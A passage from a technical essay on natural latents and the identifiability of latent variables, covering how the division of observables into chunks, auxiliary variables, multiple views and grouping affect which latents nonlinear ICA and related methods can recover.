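The size of the chunks can decide whether a latent qualifies, even when nobody re-encodes the observables. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. If each roll is its own chunk, the bias mediates between the chunks but badly fails the redundancy condition, since one roll gives very little information about the bias. If the chunks are the first 500 rolls and the last 500, each yields nearly the same estimate, and the bias is approximately natural.

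If every possible bias of the six-sided die is equally likely beforehand, one roll carries about 0.5 bits of information about the bias, 500 rolls carry 15.2 bits, and 1,000 carry 17.7. The second 500 rolls add only 2.5 bits to the first 500, or half a bit for each of the die's five free probabilities. Two single rolls share 0.06 bits of information with each other, whereas two batches of 500 share roughly 13.

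A constant latent cannot replace the bias here, although it did best for the two toy detectors. The small dependences among the 1,000 chunks add up, and a constant would leave about 475 bits of them unexplained.

An earlier article by Wentworth and Lorell, *Natural Latents: The Math*, uses a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that the latent be recoverable when any one chunk is missing. The single rolls do satisfy this form, because 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate as 1,000. However, the error bound grows with the number of chunks, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observables into a few large chunks.

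It hardly matters which rolls go into which batch. There are about 2^994 ways to split 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500, and the bias is the approximate natural latent for all of them, because the rolls are interchangeable once the bias is known. To measure how much the choice of division matters, we therefore have to count the different latents that the divisions produce, rather than the divisions themselves.

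### Whole donuts, sizes and flavours

In the comments on *Natural Latents: The Math*, a reader named Rimon described an office that receives three boxes of donuts every day. Someone takes one donut from each box and puts the three on separate napkins labelled X1, X2 and X3. Each donut is big or small, and vanilla or chocolate. All three boxes have the same ratio of big to small, but only the first two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. Rimon asked whether the extra correlation between X1 and X2 means that there is no natural latent, even though all three donuts have something in common.

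The question doesn't specify the joint distribution, so we will use a simple one. Each morning the bakery tosses three coins. The first sets the size of every donut, the second sets the flavour of boxes 1 and 2, and the third sets the flavour of box 3.

| Chunks | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|
| Three whole donuts | None |
| The three sizes | Size |
| The three flavours | None |
| Donuts 1 and 2 together, and donut 3 | Size |
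| Donuts 1 and 3 together, and donut 2 | Size, and the flavour of boxes 1 and 2 |

Over the three whole donuts, size is the largest redund. It fails to mediate, because donuts 1 and 2 still share a flavour once their size is known. One reply to Rimon proposed to split each donut into its size and its flavour, after which the sizes have a natural latent and the flavours don't. In the simple version this works. The table also shows that we can reach the same latent without looking inside any donut, by treating the first two as one chunk. (If the bakery varied the ratios from day to day, a single donut would be as poor a guide as a single roll of the die, and each chunk would have to be a boxful.)

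The same reply conceded that if we may search for a convenient way to split objects, we can probably find one that gives a natural latent for almost any collection, however unrelated its members. The proposed safeguard was to check how much of the original information the chosen aspect covers. For the donuts, size accounts for 1 bit out of 3. But this check doesn't help with the sixteen-sided die, where, whichever f we choose, X1 and X2 together cover all 4 bits of the outcome and f accounts for 2 of them.

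Rimon accepted that the donut data might be "poorly chunked" and concluded that finding chunks is a separate problem. A program could find the chunks first and then the latents, or it could try every way of chunking the data and rank the results by some measure of usefulness. For the die, the second approach would return all 2,627,625 functions as exact natural latents, so the choice among them would depend entirely on the measure of usefulness.

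### Latents that survive a change of division

The seven divisions are a better model of ordinary practice than the sixteen-sided die, because observers usually start with parts they didn't design for the purpose, such as separate instruments or separate rolls, and decide only how to group them. The four-bit example also exaggerates the effect of grouping, since each bit has just two copies. If we assign each register to one of two chunks by a coin toss, we separate the two copies of a bit only half the time. A bit with ten copies has at least one in each chunk 99.8% of the time.

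Each of the hundred detectors in the toy vessel gives an imperfect reading of the temperature. If we assign each detector to one of two chunks by a coin toss, both chunks receive at least thirty detectors in more than 99.99% of cases. Thirty detectors leave only about 0.0005 bits of uncertainty about whether the gas is hot or cold, so nearly all coarse divisions give the same latent. The exceptions are very lopsided divisions, such as one detector in the first chunk and ninety-nine in the second.

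*Computing Natural Abstractions* tests a related kind of robustness in a simulated network of 50,000 variables laid out on a plane. Each variable is a randomly weighted sum of a few of its neighbours, plus Gaussian noise. The experiment takes two distant neighbourhoods, of 109 and 129 variables, and calculates which combinations of variables in the first carry information about the second. At most seven combinations are needed to capture that information, and probably only three. When a different distant neighbourhood replaces the second, the two leading combinations barely change, with correlations of around 0.996 between the old and new.

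As the neighbourhood expands, the number of variables on its boundary grows but the number of combinations needed stays the same, so these two combinations do more than describe the boundary. The agreement breaks down when the two neighbourhoods are very close or overlap. It also holds only some of the time in random networks without a spatial layout, where any two variables are only a few steps apart.

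The experiment doesn't check the redundancy condition, so its support for natural latents is indirect. It shows that a summary can stay nearly the same when one chunk is replaced by another. But every neighbourhood is a compact region of a network whose variables and connections the experimenter specified beforehand. The experiment didn't include chunks made of arbitrary mixtures of variables from across the plane.

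### Can we call a division contrived without favouring some coordinates?

An obvious objection to the sixteen-sided die example is that nobody would divide the outcomes that way. To define X1 and X2, we need a list of which outcome belongs in which block, and that list is already f, whereas we can tell the left half of a vessel from the right without knowing the temperature. The objection is persuasive, but it's hard to turn into a test that doesn't assume a preferred description of the outcomes.

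Suppose first that the test may use only the probability distribution. All sixteen outcomes are equally likely, so shuffling them leaves the distribution unchanged, and for any two functions f, some shuffle turns one into the other. The test must therefore give the same result for all 2,627,625 functions. Counting the grid divisions for which f is the natural latent doesn't help either, because every f is equally robust in this sense. The outcomes in each block can be paired into rows in three ways and then into columns in two, so every f is the natural latent of (3 × 2)^4 = 1,296 different grid divisions.

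The problem would remain even if unequal probabilities removed the symmetry. For any observable X and any function f, we can set X1 = f(X) and X2 = X. Both chunks determine f(X), and X1 is constant once f(X) is known. So every function of every observable is an exact natural latent over some pair of variables.

We might instead forbid overlapping chunks. This would rule out both constructions, but we can't tell from the distribution of X1 and X2 alone whether they overlap. The four-symbol detectors from the previous section have the same structure as the die, with two blocks instead of four, because each detector shows the temperature plus one random bit of its own. With the detectors, the temperature physically affects two instruments, whereas with the die, an analyst copied f into two descriptions of a single throw. We can tell the cases apart because we know from the apparatus, not from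 the distribution, that we could unplug the left detector and still read the right one.

A third option is to prefer divisions with short descriptions. We can write the sixteen outcomes as four independent fair bits, w, x, y and z, and require each chunk to be a list of these bits. If X1 is (w, x, y) and X2 is (w, x, z), the latent is the shared pair (w, x). There are six such pairs, so choosing f takes about 2.6 bits instead of 21. But we could also describe the outcomes by the bits v, w, y and z, where v is 1 when w and x differ, and these are also independent and fair. The pair (v, y), which was contrived in the original description, is now simple, while (x, y) is now contrived because we have to compare v with w to obtain x.

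Freeborn (2026), in *Certifying Learned Variables*, addresses a similar difficulty with variables that machine learning discovers in physical systems. Predictive success doesn't establish that such a variable belongs to the system's large-scale physics. Freeborn requires reason to believe that the variable obeys the same relationship across an "independently specified" range of irrelevant variations. A summary learned from the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, can meet this requirement, but softness, a learned variable for glass-forming liquids, can't yet.

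The same condition gives "contrived" a usable meaning for divisions. We first settle on a family of acceptable divisions, for example all groupings of the hundred detectors, without reference to any particular latent. We can then count how many of them yield a given latent. Temperature passes easily, and a latent that appears only under a division built to contain it fails. The judgement still depends on the family, and the family favours some coordinates, namely the individual detectors. (Critics raise the same issue about particles, whose positions we can mix by a rotation into new variables, and the usual reply is that physical interactions are local.)

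Whether a division is contrived can therefore depend on facts outside the mathematics. If the manufacturer of the sixteen-sided die had printed the value of X1 in red and X2 in blue on every face, X1 and X2 would be the obvious way to divide what we see, and anyone would find f as the natural latent.

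## Why undivided data cannot fix the latents, and what an auxiliary variable adds

Colours printed on the sixteen-sided die would give an observer information that the bare outcomes lack. Researchers in independent component analysis (ICA) found that they needed extra information too, but they started from data that nobody had divided. Their standard nonlinear model is

x = f(s), with s = (s1, ..., sn).

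The latents s1 to sn are independent of one another, and an unknown function f mixes them into x, a list of n observed numbers. The function can be any smooth, invertible function. Because it is invertible, anyone who knew f could recover s from x. The samples of x have no particular order and no labels.

The data are undivided in the sense that, although x is a list, its separate entries play no part in this model. If we re-encode x with any smooth invertible function, we only replace one permitted f with another.

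### Rotating two latents

Suppose Alice explains the instrument readings from a vessel by its temperature s1 and its pressure s2. She measures each in standard deviations from its average, and each is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Bob explains the same readings by

t1 = (s1 + s2)/√2 and t2 = (s2 − s1)/√2.

A vessel with s1 = 1 and s2 = 2 has t1 = 2.12 and t2 = 0.71. The probability density of Alice's pair depends only on s1² + s2², which is 5 for this vessel, and t1² + t2² is also 5. The two sums are equal for every vessel because Bob has only rotated Alice's axes by 45 degrees. His latents are therefore independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, like hers.

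Bob also needs a mixing function that produces the right readings. He can build one from Alice's by undoing the rotation first:

f_B(t1, t2) = f((t1 − t2)/√2, (t1 + t2)/√2).

The two models now give identical readings for every vessel, so no amount of data can distinguish them. This is the rotation problem of factor analysis again, except that f may now be as complicated as a neural network, with the rotation as its first step. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) points out that variational autoencoders have this problem. These neural networks compress data into a few latents and then reconstruct the data from them, and their designers usually assume that the latents are independent and Gaussian.

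### Any function of the data can pass for a latent

Non-Gaussian latents rule out the rotation in linear ICA, but they don't help when f is unrestricted. A construction that Hyvärinen and colleagues trace to Georges Darmois in 1952 shows why.

Take two readings, x1 and x2, that depend on each other in any way. For each vessel, look at all the vessels with the same x1, and let z be the fraction of them whose x2 is lower:

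z = P(X2 < x2 | X1 = x1).

Since z is a rank among vessels with the same x1, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x1, so the two are independent. Together, x1 and z determine x2, which is the reading at that rank. A model with x1 and z as its two independent latents therefore reproduces the data perfectly, even though x1 is only one instrument's reading.

For example, let x1 and x2 be standard Gaussian readings with correlation 0.8. Given x1, the reading x2 has mean 0.8·x1 and standard deviation 0.6, so z is the rank of x2 − 0.8·x1, the part of x2 that x1 doesn't predict. If a vessel has x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.4, its x2 is one standard deviation above the prediction, so z = 0.84. If we start from x2 instead, we get x2 and the rank of x1 − 0.8·x2, a different pair of independent latents for the same data.

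Instead of starting from a reading, we can compute another smooth function of x1 and x2, such as their sum, and construct a partner independent of that function. We can also stretch each latent to have whatever distribution the theory prescribes, so assumptions about the shape of each latent's distribution can't rule out the result. Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a slightly more general construction in 1999, and later work usually cites their paper for the impossibility. The result is much like the one for natural latents over a single chunk, where every function of X qualifies.

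### Locatello's theorem and twelve thousand models

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) made the result widely known in machine learning. A representation is disentangled if a change in one true latent changes only one of the learned numbers. At the time, many researchers hoped to learn such representations from unlabelled images.

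Their theorem covers any two or more independent latents with a probability density. Infinitely many invertible functions leave the joint distribution of the latents unchanged but make every new latent depend on every old one. The proof converts each latent to a Gaussian, rotates the result, and converts back. Suppose two latents are uniform between 0 and 1, a distribution that rotation alone would not preserve, and have the values 0.90 and 0.50. The matching Gaussian values are 1.28 and 0, which a 45-degree rotation turns into 0.91 and −0.91. Converting back gives 0.82 and 0.18. If the second latent rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while the first stays at 0.90, both new latents change, to 0.86 and 0.23.

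A method that uses only x cannot determine which pair generated the images. Its output can be disentangled with respect to at most one of the two pairs.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data, and real images might have structure that the methods of the time could exploit. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of mostly synthetic images. They ran each method at six strengths of regularization (the pressure to keep the latents independent) and with 50 random seeds, which set the starting point of training. They scored the models against the true latents. Method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest.

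Some individual runs did score well, but nobody could have picked them out without labels. Settings chosen on one data set with one score did little better than a random choice on another data set with another score, matching or beating it 54.9% of the time. The experiment held the network architecture fixed, so another design might suit natural images better, but the theorem implies that any such design must contain an assumption that happens to fit the data. The researchers listed information about which observations belong together, and about their order in time, among the more promising directions.

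### Independence in every batch

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, add one more observed variable, u. It may be the time of a recording, a class label, or the sound that accompanies an image. The latents must be independent once u is known:

p(s | u) = p(s1 | u) · p(s2 | u) · ... · p(sn | u).

Their distributions must also change with u, while f stays the same throughout.

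Suppose the vessels arrive in three batches and each vessel is labeled with its batch number. Within each batch, temperature and pressure are independent Gaussians with mean 0, but their variances change from batch to batch. The numbers follow an example from Khemakhem and colleagues, in which the variances are u and u².

| Batch u | Variance of s1 | Variance of s2 | Covariance of Bob's t1 and t2 |
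|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The last column is (variance of s2 − variance of s1)/2, which follows from Bob's formulas. In batch 1, his rotated latents are as good as Alice's. In batches 2 and 3 they are correlated, which violates the requirement that latents be independent given u. For a general angle θ, the covariance is sin θ · cos θ times the difference between the variances, so only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep the latents uncorrelated in every batch. These rotations only swap the latents or flip their signs. If someone removed the batch numbers and shuffled the vessels, the Darmois construction would again give Bob as many alternatives as he liked.

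Bob isn't confined to rotations, of course. To exclude everything else, we compare the probability densities of the readings in different batches. For Alice's model,

log p(x | u) = log p(s1 | u) + log p(s2 | u) + log |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the inverse of f. The last term corrects for the way f stretches some regions and squeezes others. It is the unruly part of the problem, since f can be anything, but it is the same in every batch. When we subtract the equation for batch 1 from the other two, it disappears, leaving

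- log p(x | 2) − log p(x | 1) = (1/4)·s1² + (3/8)·s2² + a constant
- log p(x | 3) − log p(x | 1) = (1/3)·s1² + (4/9)·s2² + a constant.

The left sides depend only on the data, so Alice and Bob must agree on them. If Bob's latents are also Gaussians with mean 0 in each batch, his right sides are weighted sums of t1² and t2². These are two equations in the two unknowns s1² and s2², and neither is a multiple of the other, so we can solve them:

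s1² = a·t1² + b·t2² + c, for some numbers a, b and c.

Neither a nor b can be negative, or s1² would be negative for some vessels. They can't both be positive either, because then the right side would reach its minimum at a single point, t1 = t2 = 0. But s1² reaches its minimum along a whole line, since a vessel at the average temperature can have any pressure. An invertible function cannot turn a line into a point. So s1 depends on only one of Bob's latents, and the same argument applies to s2. Bob has found temperature and pressure, apart from their order, sign and scale.

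### How many values of u, and what kind of change

In the general theorem of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, the assumption of variability makes "enough different ways" precise. Let q_i(s_i, u) be the logarithm of p(s_i | u), where i runs over the n latents. At a given point s, each value of u has a list of 2n numbers, which are the first and second derivatives of every q_i with respect to s_i. For every point s, there must be 2n + 1 values of u whose lists meet the following condition. When we subtract one list from the other 2n, the differences must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two latents therefore need five values of u, and ten latents need twenty-one. Together with the theorem's other assumptions, this gives component-wise identifiability. The assumption of variability is the only one that they don't regard as weak or natural.

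Khemakhem and colleagues get a different count by assuming the distributions belong to an exponential family, a large class that includes the Gaussians. If u controls k parameters of each latent, nk + 1 values of u are enough. Their version also allows more observed numbers than latents, and noise with a known distribution.

| How u changes the latents | Values of u required | For two latents | What remains undetermined |
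|---|---|---|---|
| In any sufficiently varied way | 2n + 1 | 5 | Order, and an invertible function of each latent |
| Gaussian, mean and variance both change | 2n + 1 | 5 | Order, and an invertible function of each latent |
| Gaussian with a fixed mean, only the variance changes | n + 1 | 3 | Order, and an invertible function of each latent |
| Gaussian with a fixed variance, only the mean changes | n + 1 | 3 | A linear mixture of all the latents |

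The last row shows that having many values of u isn't enough. Suppose temperature and pressure have variance 1 in every batch, and only their averages differ between batches. Bob's rotated latents then have averages (m1 + m2)/√2 and (m2 − m1)/√2, where m1 and m2 are the averages of Alice's. Their covariance is zero in every batch, so even a thousand batches wouldn't rule out the rotation. To rule it out, u has to change the latents in a way that the rotated latents can't match.

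The two papers also turn the theory into learning methods. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner train a classifier to tell true pairs of x and u from pairs in which u has been shuffled. The classifier may combine x with u only through n separate features of x. With unlimited data and under the theorem's conditions, those features are the latents. Khemakhem and colleagues instead give a variational autoencoder access to u. On simulated data with five latents and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, the latents it learned had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true ones. Three autoencoders without access to u failed to recover the true latents.

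The theorems assume infinite data, but the sample size needed in practice depends on how much u changes the latents. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a sample size roughly proportional to d/(ε²Δ), where d is the number of latents, ε the tolerated error and Δ a measure of how informative u is. Halving Δ doubles the data required, and the requirement grows without limit as Δ approaches zero, which is consistent with the impossibility result. Jiang's simulations match the predictions for d and Δ, but not the prediction that the error should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. In the first configuration where the error fell at all as the sample grew, it barely changed, scaling as the sample size to the power −0.0014.

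### Why u cannot come from x

If u could be any function of x, we wouldn't need to observe anything extra. An appendix by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner argues informally that this is impossible. Suppose the first reading is x1 = s1 + s2, and we try u = x1. The two latents were independent, but once we know their sum is 3, learning that s1 is 1 tells us that s2 is 2. Conditioning on u makes them completely dependent, which violates the model's main assumption. Adding noise to u weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it.

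They also argue more generally that if a u computed from x could make the latents identifiable, then x alone would have been enough, and the Darmois construction proves that it isn't. They conclude that u must add information to x, and that this information must be, in a loose sense, "sufficiently independent" of the information in x.

The sum example shows only that one choice of u fails. The general argument covers any u computed from x, but it holds when f is unrestricted and we know nothing else about the latents. Some methods do obtain u from the data, but they need further assumptions. Hyvärinen and colleagues mention one by Willetts and Paige (2021), which learns u from the observations by solving a secondary task. Without some restriction on f or on the latents, the learned u would be another function of x, and Bob could still replace the latents with his own.

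*Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) tests the boundary more directly, because it uses one of the latents as u. In its example, x is a camera image of a robotic arm, and the latents include the arm's joint angles and the forces on it. Software can often extract a joint angle from the image. Once we fix the angle of one joint, the movements of the joints before and after it may become independent, so the angle can serve as u even though it comes from x.

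This doesn't contradict the appendix, where u was a mixture of two latents. Here u is a single latent, and the others are independent given it. But we have to know this already, since the Darmois construction can make almost any function of the image look like a latent. Kim and colleagues assume that we know which quantities are true latents and that we have the causal graph among all of them. The new information comes from these assumptions, not from the value of u.

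They also require f to preserve volume. The joint angle affects the image directly, so f effectively changes with u, and log |det J(x)| no longer cancels when we subtract one equation from another. Preserving volume makes this term zero. Even then, they recover the latents only in blocks, one for each group of latents that is independent of the rest given u.

Using every observed latent as u can make hidden latents dependent on each other. This happens when two hidden latents both influence an observed one, and it is the same effect as conditioning on the sum. Kim and colleagues use the causal graph to leave such observed latents out of u. In simulated images of a pendulum and its shadow, they supplied the pendulum's angle and the light's position, and their model learned the shadow's length and position as largely separate latents.

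Data with a known order may not need a separate u. If temperature and pressure fluctuate independently of each other over time, today's temperature must be independent of the pressure today, yesterday and at every other delay. These extra requirements can exclude Bob's alternatives, just as the extra batches did. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues, 2021) proves component-wise identifiability for such sequences, and for data arranged in space, even when the noise has an unknown distribution. The dependence over time or space must be strong enough and not too close to Gaussian. The method needs no labels, but it does need the order or spatial arrangement of the observations, which shuffling would destroy.

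### Restricting the mixing function or the latents

The remaining ways around the problem leave x as it is and permit fewer models. Some restrictions on f are too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the matrix of derivatives of f must be orthogonal everywhere, so that f never stretches or skews anything, then f must be linear, apart from a constant shift. It is difficult to find a condition that excludes Bob's alternatives but still allows interesting nonlinear functions.

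Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, propose sparsity, which means that each latent affects only some of the observed numbers. For every latent there must be a set of observed numbers that have that latent, and no other, in common. Three instruments can satisfy this:

| Instrument | Latents that affect it |
|---|---|
| x1 | s1, s2 |
| x2 | s2, s3 |
| x3 | s1, s3 |

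The first and third instruments have only s1 in common, the first and second only s2, and the second and third only s3. If Bob rotates the latents, his mixing function typically needs more connections between latents and instruments than Alice's, so a learner who looks for the model with the fewest connections will reject Bob's. Under further technical conditions, Zheng and colleagues prove component-wise identifiability without u. A similar condition rules out the rotation even for linear mixtures of Gaussian latents, which researchers had thought impossible.

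The condition depends on how we record the observation. Suppose the laboratory stores x1 + x2 and x1 + 2·x2 instead of x1 and x2, and each instrument's reading is a simple sum of its latents. The file contains the same information, since the original readings can be recovered from it. But the first two entries now depend on all three latents and the third still depends on s1 and s3, so no set of entries has exactly one latent in common, and the condition fails for every latent. Sparsity thus depends on the observation's coordinates, much as a family of acceptable divisions depended on the individual detectors in the toy vessel.

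Khemakhem and colleagues prove that with a flexible f, no fixed distribution of the latents makes the model identifiable. This includes mixture priors, in which each sample's latents come from one of several Gaussian clusters and nobody observes which. The cluster acts as an unobserved u, and it helps only if f is restricted too. In 2022 Bohdan Kivva and colleagues combined a mixture prior with a mixing function made of linear pieces. This approach also depends on the coordinates of x, though less heavily than sparsity does. Replacing the readings with their sums and differences would keep the pieces linear, but cubing each reading would make them curved.

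The theorems with an observed u and an unrestricted f do not require such coordinates. If we scramble the entries of x with any smooth invertible function but keep each x paired with its u, the same latents remain identifiable. The learner still has to know which part of the record is x and which part is u.

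## Views and groups of measurements as side information

In many experiments, both parts of the record are observations of the same situation, made with different instruments. The learner then has no batch number or time index and knows only which instrument produced each reading. This divides the observables into chunks, one per instrument, which the literature calls views, modalities or groups. Under several theorems, latents can be recovered from such a division, but all of these theorems require assumptions about the chunks beyond their labels.

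### Two panels on one vessel

Suppose two instrument panels monitor the same vessel, and each mixes temperature and pressure in its own unknown way. In *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019) asked whether a learner could recover the two quantities from both panels together when it could not recover them from either alone. The title refers to the Rosetta Stone, which carries one decree in three versions, one of which its decipherer could already read, whereas the learner has only two versions and can read neither.

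In their simplest model,

x1 = f1(s) and x2 = f2(g(s, n)).

The latents in s are independent of one another, f1 and f2 can be any smooth invertible functions, and g uses the noise n to disturb each latent separately. The second panel therefore depends on slightly wrong values of temperature and pressure, and the two errors are unrelated.

These errors are essential. Without them, x2 would be f2(f1⁻¹(x1)), which is only a re-encoding of x1, and every alternative that Bob could build for one panel would fit both. With them, we can compare how likely two readings are together with how likely they are separately:

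log p(x1, x2) − log p(x1) − log p(x2) = Σ_i [log p(g_i | s_i) − log p(g_i)].

The terms for how f1 and f2 stretch the data cancel, as they did between batches when the learner had an auxiliary variable. The right side is a sum with one term for each latent, and Alice and Bob must get the same total for every pair of readings.

This restricts Bob only if the errors depend on the latents in enough different ways. Gresele and colleagues call this condition "sufficiently distinct views", and it closely resembles the assumption of variability for auxiliary variables. It can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose temperature and pressure are standard Gaussians, and g adds Gaussian noise of equal variance to each. If Bob rotates the latents behind both panels by 45 degrees, his latents and the rotated errors are all still independent, so the second panel doesn't rule out his latents. Cauchy noise, which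 has much heavier tails, does satisfy the condition.

When the condition holds, the latents are component-wise identifiable from the exact panel. The method trains a classifier to predict whether two readings come from the same vessel. Only the latents connect the two panels, so the classifier must extract them to make this prediction.

If both panels have errors, the learner recovers two versions of each latent, one distorted by each panel's errors. It recovers the true value only in the limit, either as one panel's errors shrink to zero or as the number of panels grows without bound. The second case also requires additive errors and further conditions on the recovered signals.

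This theorem requires that both panels depend on all the latents, that the latents be independent, and that the errors not mix the latents. The two panels are also independent given the true temperature and pressure, so these latents mediate between them. But a noisy panel does not determine the latents exactly.

### What two views share exactly

Often two views share some latents exactly and differ in others. A photograph and a recoloured copy show the same object in different hues. von Kügelgen and colleagues call the shared latents content, c, and the others style, s. The two images are

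x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃),

with the same invertible function f for both. The latents no longer have to be independent. Content may influence style, and the latents within each block may depend on one another, provided that their joint density is positive almost everywhere.

The theorem also allows the two styles to depend on each other, within limits. For each pair of images, a random subset of the style variables changes and the rest keep their old values. The new values of the changing variables come from a density p(s̃_A | s_A), where A is the subset. This density may depend on the old values, but it must meet three conditions:

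- Every style variable belongs to some subset that has a positive probability of changing.
- The density is smooth in both the old and the new values.
- Around any old values there is an open region in which every combination of new values has positive density.

The new hue may therefore be close to the old one, or even the same in some pairs. The third condition excludes styles that change only in a fixed relation to each other. If the hues of the object and the lamp always shift by the same amount, their difference is the same in both images, and no method based on what the images share could distinguish this difference from content.

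Each image determines the content, so the content is a redund. It need not be a mediator, because the styles may be correlated, and then the two images can remain dependent even when we know the content.

To find the content, von Kügelgen and colleagues train an encoder g that maps each image to a point in a unit cube with as many dimensions as there are content variables. The encoder minimizes

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

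The first term penalizes differences between the encoder's outputs for the two images. An encoder that gives every image the same output would minimize this term, so the second term rewards high differential entropy to prevent that. On the unit cube, differential entropy is at most zero, and only the uniform distribution reaches zero. The loss is therefore at least zero, and it equals zero when the two outputs always agree and are uniformly distributed over the cube.

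A loss of zero is attainable because the Darmois construction, also used to prove that undivided data are not enough for identifiability, can turn the content into uniform variables. Any encoder that attains zero block-identifies the content. Its outputs cannot depend on style, or they would sometimes differ within a pair. They must also keep all the content, because a smooth map whose outputs are uniform on the cube cannot discard or merge any of it.

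The learner has to know how many content variables there are. In simulations, an encoder with too few dimensions learned a mixture that lost some content, and one with too many encoded style in the extra dimensions because that raised the entropy. The data had five content and five style variables. When all the latents were independent, an encoder with five dimensions predicted content with an R² of 1.00, which means perfect prediction, and style with an R² of 0.07. When style depended on content, the scores were 0.99 and 0.80. The higher style score is consistent with the theorem, because much of the style can then be predicted from content.

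A test on rendered images of seven kinds of object shows how much the results depend on the pairing. Some rows of the results are below, with scores for how well the encoder's output predicted each property.

| How the two images differ | Object class | Object position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hues changed before rendering | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Colour distortion of the image | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
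| Large crops of the image | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

Background hue counts as content when the images in a pair differ by cropping and as style when they differ in colour. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore warn that the choice of augmentation (the operation that produces the second image) implicitly decides what is content. Choosing the augmentation thus selects the latent, as choosing the division did for the four registers.

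The object class never changes within a pair, so the theorem predicts that the encoder will always recover it. The encoder failed to do so when the only augmentation was colour distortion or cropping. One likely reason is that these operations produce images that the generative model could not. For example, colour distortion creates combinations of colours that no setting of the true hues would produce, and the encoder may use these extra features instead of the class.

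### Many partial views

With more than two views, different sets of views can share different latents. A patient's X-ray may show a broken bone, an MRI scan may show damage to the surrounding tissue, and a blood sample may show an infection. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lets each view depend on its own subset of the latents through its own invertible function. The latents may influence one another, within a view or across views.

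They prove that the latents common to any set of views are block-identified, again by aligning encoders and keeping entropy high. Their running example has four views and six latents:

- View 1 depends on z1, z2, z3, z4 and z5.
- View 2 depends on z1, z2, z3, z5 and z6.
- View 3 depends on z1, z2, z3, z4 and z6.
- View 4 depends on z1, z2, z4, z5 and z6.

Views 1 and 2 have z1, z2, z3 and z5 in common. Adding view 3 reduces this block to z1, z2 and z3, and adding view 4 reduces it to z1 and z2. If z3 is independent of z1 and z2, we can subtract the block of z1 and z2 from the block of z1, z2 and z3 to obtain z3 alone. The other sets of three views give z4, z5 and z6 in the same way. But every view contains both z1 and z2, so no comparison of views can separate them.

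Intersections of identified blocks are always identified. Subtracting one block from another requires the part removed to be independent of the part that remains, and combining two overlapping blocks requires their common part and both remainders to be mutually independent. Given a diagram of which views depend on which latents, these rules determine how finely the theorem divides the latents.

The same rules cover the two touching vessels from earlier, which had equal temperatures but different amounts of gas. Suppose the instruments on each vessel report, without error, some unknown invertible function of the vessel's temperature and amount of gas. If we treat each vessel as a view, the temperature is shared and therefore identified. Each amount of gas belongs to only one view, but we can recover the amounts too if they are independent of the temperature.

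A separate encoder for every set of views would quickly become impractical, so Yao and colleagues also prove a version with one encoder per view and switches that select which of its outputs belong to each shared block. The learner must know how many latents generate each view, but not how many each set of views shares. The theorem applies to a solution that shares as many latents as possible among those that align the views. Finding such a solution is hard in practice, and Yao and colleagues suggest treating the block sizes as settings to tune.

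In a simulation of the four-view example with independent latents, the learned blocks predicted the shared latents with an R² near 1 and the others with an R² near 0. A harder experiment used pairs of images in which a random subset of the latents differed. On a standard measure of disentanglement, where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.42 on images of objects moved by a robotic arm and 0.30 on rendered scenes. Ada-GVAE, an earlier method that also learns from pairs, scored 0.11 and 0.09. Both methods have identifiability theorems, so the low scores show that results in practice can fall far short of the theory. Yao and colleagues suspect that their method did better because it doesn't need to reconstruct images.

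### Groups that share no latents

The content theorem relies on latents that are exactly the same in several chunks. Morioka and Hyvärinen (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables*, start from the opposite situation, in which every latent belongs to exactly one group. They assume that the grouping is "known a priori" and that the mixing function splits along it:

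x = [f1(s1), ..., fM(sM)].

Here M is the number of groups, and s1 to sM are lists of latents, one per group. Each function is smooth and invertible and may differ from the others. In one example, a laboratory measures which parts of each cell's DNA are accessible, how active its genes are (from RNA), and how much of each protein it contains. Each kind of measurement forms a group with its own latents.

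The groups provide information about one another because their latents interact. The joint density of the latents is

p(s) ∝ Π_m exp(φ̄_m(s_m)) · Π exp(λ_ab · φ(s_a, s_b)),

where the second product covers all ordered pairs of latents in different groups. Within a group, φ̄_m allows any dependence at all. Between groups, the latents interact only in pairs. The number λ_ab is the strength of the influence of s_a on s_b, and the function φ gives its form, which is the same for every pair.

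Their Theorem 1 needs two further assumptions. The first is that each latent has a direct link to at least one latent in another group, and that the links differ enough within a group. To check this, we write the strengths of the links in a matrix, with one row for each latent's outgoing influences and another for its incoming ones. After we delete the all-zero rows, no row may be a weighted sum of the others.

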